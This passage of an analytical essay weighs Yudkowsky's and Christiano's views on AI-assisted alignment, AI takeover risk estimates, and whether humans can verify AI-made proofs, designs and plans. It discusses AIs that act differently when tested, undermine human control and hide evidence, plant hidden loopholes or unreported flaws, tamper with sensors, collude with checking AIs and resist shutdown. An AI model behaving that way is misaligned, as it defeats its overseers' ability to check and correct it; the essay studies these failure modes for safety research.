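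Someone replied that these aren't central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. In both cases a computer can score each attempt, so an AI can try thousands of variations and keep the best. An attack either works or doesn't, and in weak-to-strong experiments researchers usually know the right answers and can count how many the stronger model matches. Nobody can test in this way whether a superintelligence would stay loyal once it could take over. Kosoy had made a similar point in 2023, when she suggested that the goals of AI research might be much easier to specify precisely than those of alignment research, which would make training data for AI research easier to produce.

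The first commenter thought that current systems could still help automate the less measurable work, for instance by learning to review it. That may be right, but the published results don't show it. One of those results, a better way to attack language models, also illustrates point 8, because it is as useful to criminals as to the people who defend the models.

lc wrote that developers were already using AI models very heavily in their own research outside alignment, and that this hadn't yet led to the sharp gain in capability that Yudkowsky expects. If so, AI can be useful to researchers without immediately causing such a gain.

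A commenter doubted that the use was heavy in any sense that matters. The commenter said that models were only beginning to try out ideas by themselves without going in circles, and that people still had to stay involved because the models couldn't judge their own work for long. On this view, the lack of a sharp gain is unsurprising and is weak evidence about what will happen once models can work alone.

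Both accounts give some support to disagreement 7, because AI was helping with frontier research while it was apparently still too weak to take over. Christiano hoped for this kind of period. But neither account reports how much AI sped up the research, or whether alignment research benefited proportionately.

The period when AI is useful but not yet dangerous may be short, since a model that is safe because of its limits stops being safe when it loses them. One of lc's commenters thought that Anthropic's safety reports justified less and less confidence in its models' alignment, even before any model could improve itself. The commenter noted that the company's methods for detecting misalignment depend heavily on its models being too weak to hide it. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in November that AI systems can already notice that someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour to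 what they think the evaluator wants.

### AI-assisted alignment research as a pivotal weak act

If AIs too weak to be dangerous helped developers solve alignment during this period, that would be extremely valuable, but it probably wouldn't be a pivotal weak act in Yudkowsky's sense. The AIs would be passively safe, at least if people could catch their mistakes. People could do the same research without them, but perhaps not in time. However, a solution wouldn't by itself stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. A careless laboratory could ignore it, and a malicious one could use it to build an AI that obeyed terrible orders.

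A careful developer could still use the alignment solution to build a strong, aligned AI, which could perform the pivotal act or help governments enforce a halt. By the list's definition, the strong AI would be doing the pivotal part, so point 7 would still hold. But it would lose much of its force. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that people will have to align a dangerous system, and that would be far less frightening if thousands of tireless researchers had already worked out how.

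Kosoy's wording suits this case better. She shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", which she thinks carries too many assumptions and leads to unproductive political arguments. She prefers "AI defense system", meaning a defense against unaligned AI. This term makes clear that someone has to design an aligned AI capable enough to be part of the system, but leaves open what the system would look like and whether that AI is built in stages.

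### Christiano's warnings in 2026

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longtime believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, and his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) explains why he had become more worried. He writes that there is now a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the AI industry isn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

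One of Christiano's reasons is that AI may soon do all AI research by itself. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and he thinks it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Better algorithms would then immediately produce more and better AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. If this feedback is strong enough, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

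His other reason is that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. This could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence, and he thinks recent incidents show that the possibility is more than theoretical.

He repeated the warning in November, in three public lectures in Toronto and in an interview. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) both quote much of the first lecture. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) contains the interview. His estimates differ partly because he was estimating different things.

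| Date | What he was estimating | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Loss of control | One year | 4% | Christiano |
| September | Loss of control | Three years | 15% | Christiano |
| November | AI takeover, if development is as fast as possible | Three years | "something like a coin flip" | Wells |
| November | Death, enslavement or collateral damage from misaligned AI | One year | "maybe 20 percent" | Wilkins |
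| November | AI takeover | One year | More like 10% than 1% | Patel |

The first and last rows are the most comparable, and they suggest that he became more worried within two months. But in the interview he was only choosing between 10% and 1%, and he describes the September figures as rough statements of his own beliefs.

These warnings fit some parts of Christiano's 2022 reply better than others. Even then he thought AI would probably take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, with a real chance of it taking only months. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Christiano's picture remarkably close to the one Christiano might have given in 2016, apart from the timing.

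In Disagreement 7, written in 2022, Christiano said that self-improvement wouldn't quickly lead to a lethal regime, because AI would speed up alignment as well. He now says an intelligence explosion would greatly increase the danger from misalignment, by making the technical problem harder and by quickly making the consequences of failure worse. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could help a great deal and still not help enough. But the second makes the first much less reassuring.

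His warnings don't show that he has changed his mind about pivotal acts. The September statement doesn't mention them or withdraw disagreement 5. It says developers should improve their safeguards, slow down where necessary, share evidence about the risks and work towards common standards, and that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. In November he went further and said that laboratories should stop work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Patel reports that the pause would last until the laboratories can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through the explosion, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models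 going wrong.

None of these measures requires one laboratory to overpower the others. Someone can think a takeover is close and still think a pivotal act would be a terrible way to prevent it, so his higher estimates aren't evidence either way.

He still seems to be counting on AI's help. By Patel's account, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. People might then have only a few months to decide whether to believe the AIs.

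## Whether people can check a plan they could not have made

People don't have to trust an AI if they can check what it gives them. They could ask a very capable AI for a way to stop every other dangerous AGI project, study the answer, and act on it only if they found nothing wrong. In point 30 of the list, Yudkowsky argues that this can't work:

1. If people could carry out a pivotal act today, they wouldn't need an AI for it. The AI must therefore have worked out something they don't know.
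2. At the very least, it knows that a certain series of actions leads to the world they want.
3. People who lacked this knowledge can't work out everything those actions would do.
4. An AI whose plans people fully understand in advance is much weaker than they are in that field.
5. So there is no output of an AGI that people can check and then safely use to save the world.

He counts such an output as another form of pivotal weak act. The AI itself might be very dangerous, and people would be relying on the check, not the AI's weakness, to protect them.

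Three neighbouring points support step 3. An AGI that is smarter than people in some field will consider options they would never think of, so they can't review its search to see what it passed over (point 28). Its output then acts on a huge world that people only partly understand, so they can't tell from the output whether the results will be good (point 29). An AI that understands its situation can also choose what to show people, so watching its behaviour won't reliably reveal anything it wants to hide, including how clever it is (point 31).

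Later in the list, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century who sees the correct design of an air conditioner but still wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the machine depends on physics that nobody knew then. If that person had a working machine and electricity, they could switch it on and feel the cold air, but they wouldn't learn that a common refrigerant damages the ozone layer when it leaks. Twentieth-century engineers understood air conditioners well and still missed that for decades.

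People can often confirm that something does what its maker promised, even if they could never have made it, but it is much harder to confirm that it does nothing terrible as well. Step 3 is therefore convincing only about harmful side effects.

It also requires more than people need. Nobody foresees everything that an ordinary plan will do, and Yudkowsky's own standard for success is low. By that standard, people checking an AI's plan have to establish that it probably won't kill a billion people. They don't have to predict lesser effects, such as changes in house prices.

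### Christiano's reply

In disagreement 19 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says it doesn't fit practical experience of research and development, where checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field. Both DeepMind researchers who commented on point 30 also rejected the claim.

When a reader asked for examples, Christiano answered that recognizing a good computer science paper is easier than writing one, and that confirming a theory in physics is easier than inventing it. Testing whether a GPU or a quantum computer works is also far easier than building one. He thinks ideas in philosophy and alignment are likewise easier to check than to produce, especially if the author has to justify them convincingly.

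Computer scientists have a precise version of this claim. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. But with three billion users there are more than 10²²⁰⁰ possible groups, and nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying them all. Most computer scientists believe that solutions to many problems really are much harder to find than to check, an unproved conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

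More familiar tasks can also be much easier to check than to do. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly check that the site is working. Checking that it is secure takes longer.

How far Christiano's claim goes depends on what people are checking.

### Checking a proof

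Mathematical proofs are the clearest case in his favour, although human readers make mistakes. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, until someone found the error. They can now avoid this kind of mistake with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The two formulas also differ only in their signs for larger grids. There is a fast way to compute the determinant.

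The theorem is that the permanent has no such shortcut. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows the number of additions and multiplications for an *n* × *n* grid grows at least as fast as 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)), for some constant *c*. This bound eventually exceeds any polynomial *n*^*k*, because *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*) and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) gives OpenAI's slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

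Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long, has no human author, and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean. Lean checked every line, and it would have rejected a false step even if the author had been trying to cheat. But, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out, Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people had in mind. A dishonest author could change a definition slightly and prove something worthless. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

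People can use software to check a mathematical result without understanding the proof itself. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for as long as he had known her, could not read the paper without help from an AI. The proof assistant Lean had nevertheless checked the proof.

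This is a counterexample to the idea that people can't check what they couldn't have worked out themselves. But it doesn't contradict point 29, because a proof has no side effects to foresee.

Putting an argument into Lean can itself be hard. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step that is very complicated to formalize, but so obvious that Fortnow left it out when he explained the proof in January 2025. Fortnow wrote the post to explain why some of OpenAI's results had no Lean proof. By the time he published it, OpenAI had released one for his main example, so this obstacle seems to be shrinking quickly.

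### Testing a design

Buyers who couldn't design a computer chip can still run programs on a new one and see whether the answers are right and how quickly they arrive. But suppose the designer has added a circuit that gives away control of the machine when it receives one particular 128-bit number. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss the circuit, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers. Someone who had tried a trillion every second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 800 million of them.

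A proof can cover every input at once. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to be extremely slow, and engineers spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system. According to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, AI can now automate the most difficult and time-consuming parts of the work.

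These proofs guarantee only specific properties under specific conditions. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that their answers are correct.

A commenter under Christiano's reply thought the basic weakness of formal methods was that saying precisely what a program should do is usually about as hard as writing it. This is less of a problem when one specification covers many programs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes tasks, such as translation, for which people define correctness once and apply that definition to every program the AI produces, so the human work doesn't grow with the AI's output. People can also write a rule for memory safety once and reuse it, but nobody has written such a rule for "won't help anyone take over the world".

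Neither the proof of VP ≠ VNP nor the security proofs would stop another AGI project. The security proofs might still reduce the danger a little, since a rogue AI would have fewer flaws to exploit.

### Foreseeing what a plan will do

Suppose an AI drafts a treaty to halt AGI development. The diplomats understand every sentence, but they can't tell from reading it what governments and companies will do once it is in force. A limit on large data centres might lead companies to build hundreds of small ones, or a government might sign the treaty and later violate it.

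People who draft treaties face the same uncertainty and often get things wrong, but mostly by accident. A deceptive AI could add flaws deliberately, for instance by defining "data centre" in a way that leaves out the kind of machine it intends to run on. The diplomats would then have to find a loophole that something cleverer than them had designed to escape their notice.

Yudkowsky writes about understanding a plan before anyone carries it out, but people can also check a plan as they go, if it moves slowly and they can undo each step. They could amend the treaty later, for example. Checking as they go wouldn't help with machines built to burn all the GPUs. One of lc's commenters, who was more sceptical of point 30 than of most of the list, thought people could in principle understand such machines. But it might take them months or years to be sure that the machines would attack only GPUs,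 and not people or the AI's off-switch. That is too long if rivals are only a few months behind.

Checking along the way also fails if the harm stays hidden until nobody can reverse it. Christiano admits in a footnote to his reply that many bad actions may have no recognizable consequences for years. He adds that an AI might tamper with the sensors people rely on, using facts or reasoning completely unfamiliar to them. They might not recognize the tampering even after examining the AI's proposed actions for a very long time. Yudkowsky says something similar in point 30.

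Christiano also says, in disagreement 21, that the ease of checking isn't part of his central hopes for alignment. He thinks people can check a great deal of useful work, but he doesn't claim they could check every plan an AI might give them.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks even the general rule that checking is easier than solving is an illusion. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he argues that it comes from looking at the wrong sample. P ≠ NP is a claim about problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier than solving for other problems.

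His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But checking is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell for every program whether it will halt.

Christiano replied that people who delegate work don't have to accept every program they are given. If he asked for a program that halts and couldn't tell whether the one he got did, he would send it back and ask for another. Other commenters added that the author can supply evidence. For example, if someone multiplies two large primes, it is very hard to tell from the result alone that it has exactly two prime factors. But if they hand over the primes, anyone with a computer can check.

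It makes sense to require an AI to show people that its plan is safe, because this leaves the hard work to the AI. But people then have to reject every plan whose safety the AI can't demonstrate to them, and Yudkowsky would say that this includes every plan powerful enough to be pivotal.

Wentworth answered that the halting example is about adversaries, because a checker has to handle *every* input, including those chosen to fool them. He thinks reviewers can check scientific papers only because nobody expects them to catch every error. If missing one meant a death sentence, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either. Christiano thinks a meaningful chance of catching a cheat is enough for delegating work to AI.

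They seem to be thinking of different tasks for the AI. People gain a lot from a thousand AI-written research papers if reviewers catch most of the bad ones, but a single missed flaw in an AI's plan for remaking the world may be fatal. Christiano's standard therefore suits his many partial reductions in risk much better than it suits a pivotal act.

What people do after rejecting a plan matters too. Suppose a check catches nine harmful plans out of ten. A misaligned AI's first harmful plan gets through 10% of the time, which would meet Yudkowsky's low bar. But if people ask for another plan after each rejection, the chance that at least one harmful plan gets through passes 50% on the seventh attempt. Asking again is dangerous when the rejected plan was an attempt to deceive, and people may not be able to tell such a plan from one that was merely unclear and is fine to send back.

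Christiano's best answer is that people can easily check a claimed flaw, even when they could never have found it themselves. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but once somebody points to one, the owner can usually confirm it quickly, if necessary by letting them break in. So people could have some AIs look for flaws in other AIs' work. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the same argument in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He would struggle to find subtle bugs in a large body of AI-written code, but if another AI pointed out possible bugs, he could judge much more easily whether they were real.

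Christiano had looked at some results from a contest in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for examples that stay hard to recognize even after they are pointed out, and said he hadn't seen any. Wentworth thought that not having seen any was very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice such examples. Christiano answered that people could look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software a successful attack proves that the flaw is real.

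Christiano's argument seems stronger, at least for software. But another commenter raised a more serious problem. People could keep fixing the flaws an AI reports for a long time without ever learning that none are left. Confirming a reported flaw is like checking that 300 listed people are all Facebook friends with each other, while confirming that there are no flaws is like showing that no such group exists anywhere on Facebook, which can't be done by checking a short list. Another commenter said showing that a plan contains no hidden, world-ending message is the same kind of problem.

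To judge how much it means when an AI critic finds no flaws in a plan, people could plant flaws in other plans and see how many the critic finds. This works only if the critic tries as hard on the real plan as on the tests. In point 35, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines and hides an offer in the design to share the universe with whichever AI is checking it. In disagreement 24, Christiano says developers needn't rely on the critic's incentives, because they can keep training and selecting AIs until they find one that raises compelling objections. He also expects early AIs to be too messy to make deals by reading one another's code. If he is right, critics would be useful for a while, but probably not against the much more capable AIs that Yudkowsky has in mind.

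### Superhuman work that people can follow

lc thinks point 30 is "straightforwardly wrong", and his evidence is the AI security work that surpasses his own but that he could follow if the models explained it. He adds that they often help him fix his own applications without using any fact about them that he didn't know at the start. This contradicts step 1, since what people lack may be labour and not knowledge. Christiano suggests something similar in disagreement 22. He thinks AI's speed and low cost could transform the world well before it understands much that people don't.

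A commenter replied that lc was leaving out deception. In point 30, Yudkowsky says that nobody could be certain of seeing through an unaligned *human* as smart as themselves who was trying to fool them. The models that help lc presumably aren't trying to fool him. If a model found twenty-one flaws in his application and reported twenty, he could confirm all twenty and still be in danger from the one it left out. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers found that harmful training data can pass safety screening, so the worry isn't limited to superintelligence.

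lc's example therefore shows that people can follow superhuman work when the AI cooperates. That is useful, but it doesn't let them do without alignment, which was the attraction of checking the work in the first place.

### What would count as a checkable pivotal output

To refute point 30, someone would have to name an output that people can't produce themselves, that they can check even if the AI is lying, and whose use would stop every other dangerous AGI project. A machine-checked proof can meet the first two conditions. A treaty might meet the third if governments enforced it, but people couldn't reliably detect a clever AI's deception by reading it.

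The nearest proposal is a formally verified AI design. An untrusted AI would design a powerful new AI and prove that it was safe. A program like Lean would check the proof, so people would need to read only the statement of what had been proved. They could then build the new AI and have it perform a pivotal act or help governments enforce a halt. They would still depend on the new AI being aligned, but they wouldn't need to trust the AI that designed it.

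The difficulty is in stating what to prove. "This program never crashes with a memory error" is a claim only about a program, while "This AI will not kill a billion people" is also a claim about the people and about the factories, laboratories and governments the AI might influence. Proving it would require a mathematical description of all of them, and the proof would be only as reliable as that description. Yudkowsky's point 29 therefore applies here too.

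People could try to prove something narrower, such as that the AI always stops when its operators press a button. Such an AI could still persuade them not to press the button, or run a copy of itself somewhere else. MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. Christiano doesn't think MIRI's failure shows that nobody can find one, and AI may by now be better at looking for one than MIRI was.

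Even with the right statement to prove, researchers might not be able to prove it for the kind of AI that companies build today, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that they only partly understand. A design simple enough to verify might be slower or less capable than its unverified rivals, and its builders would then have to use the weaker system to stop those rivals.
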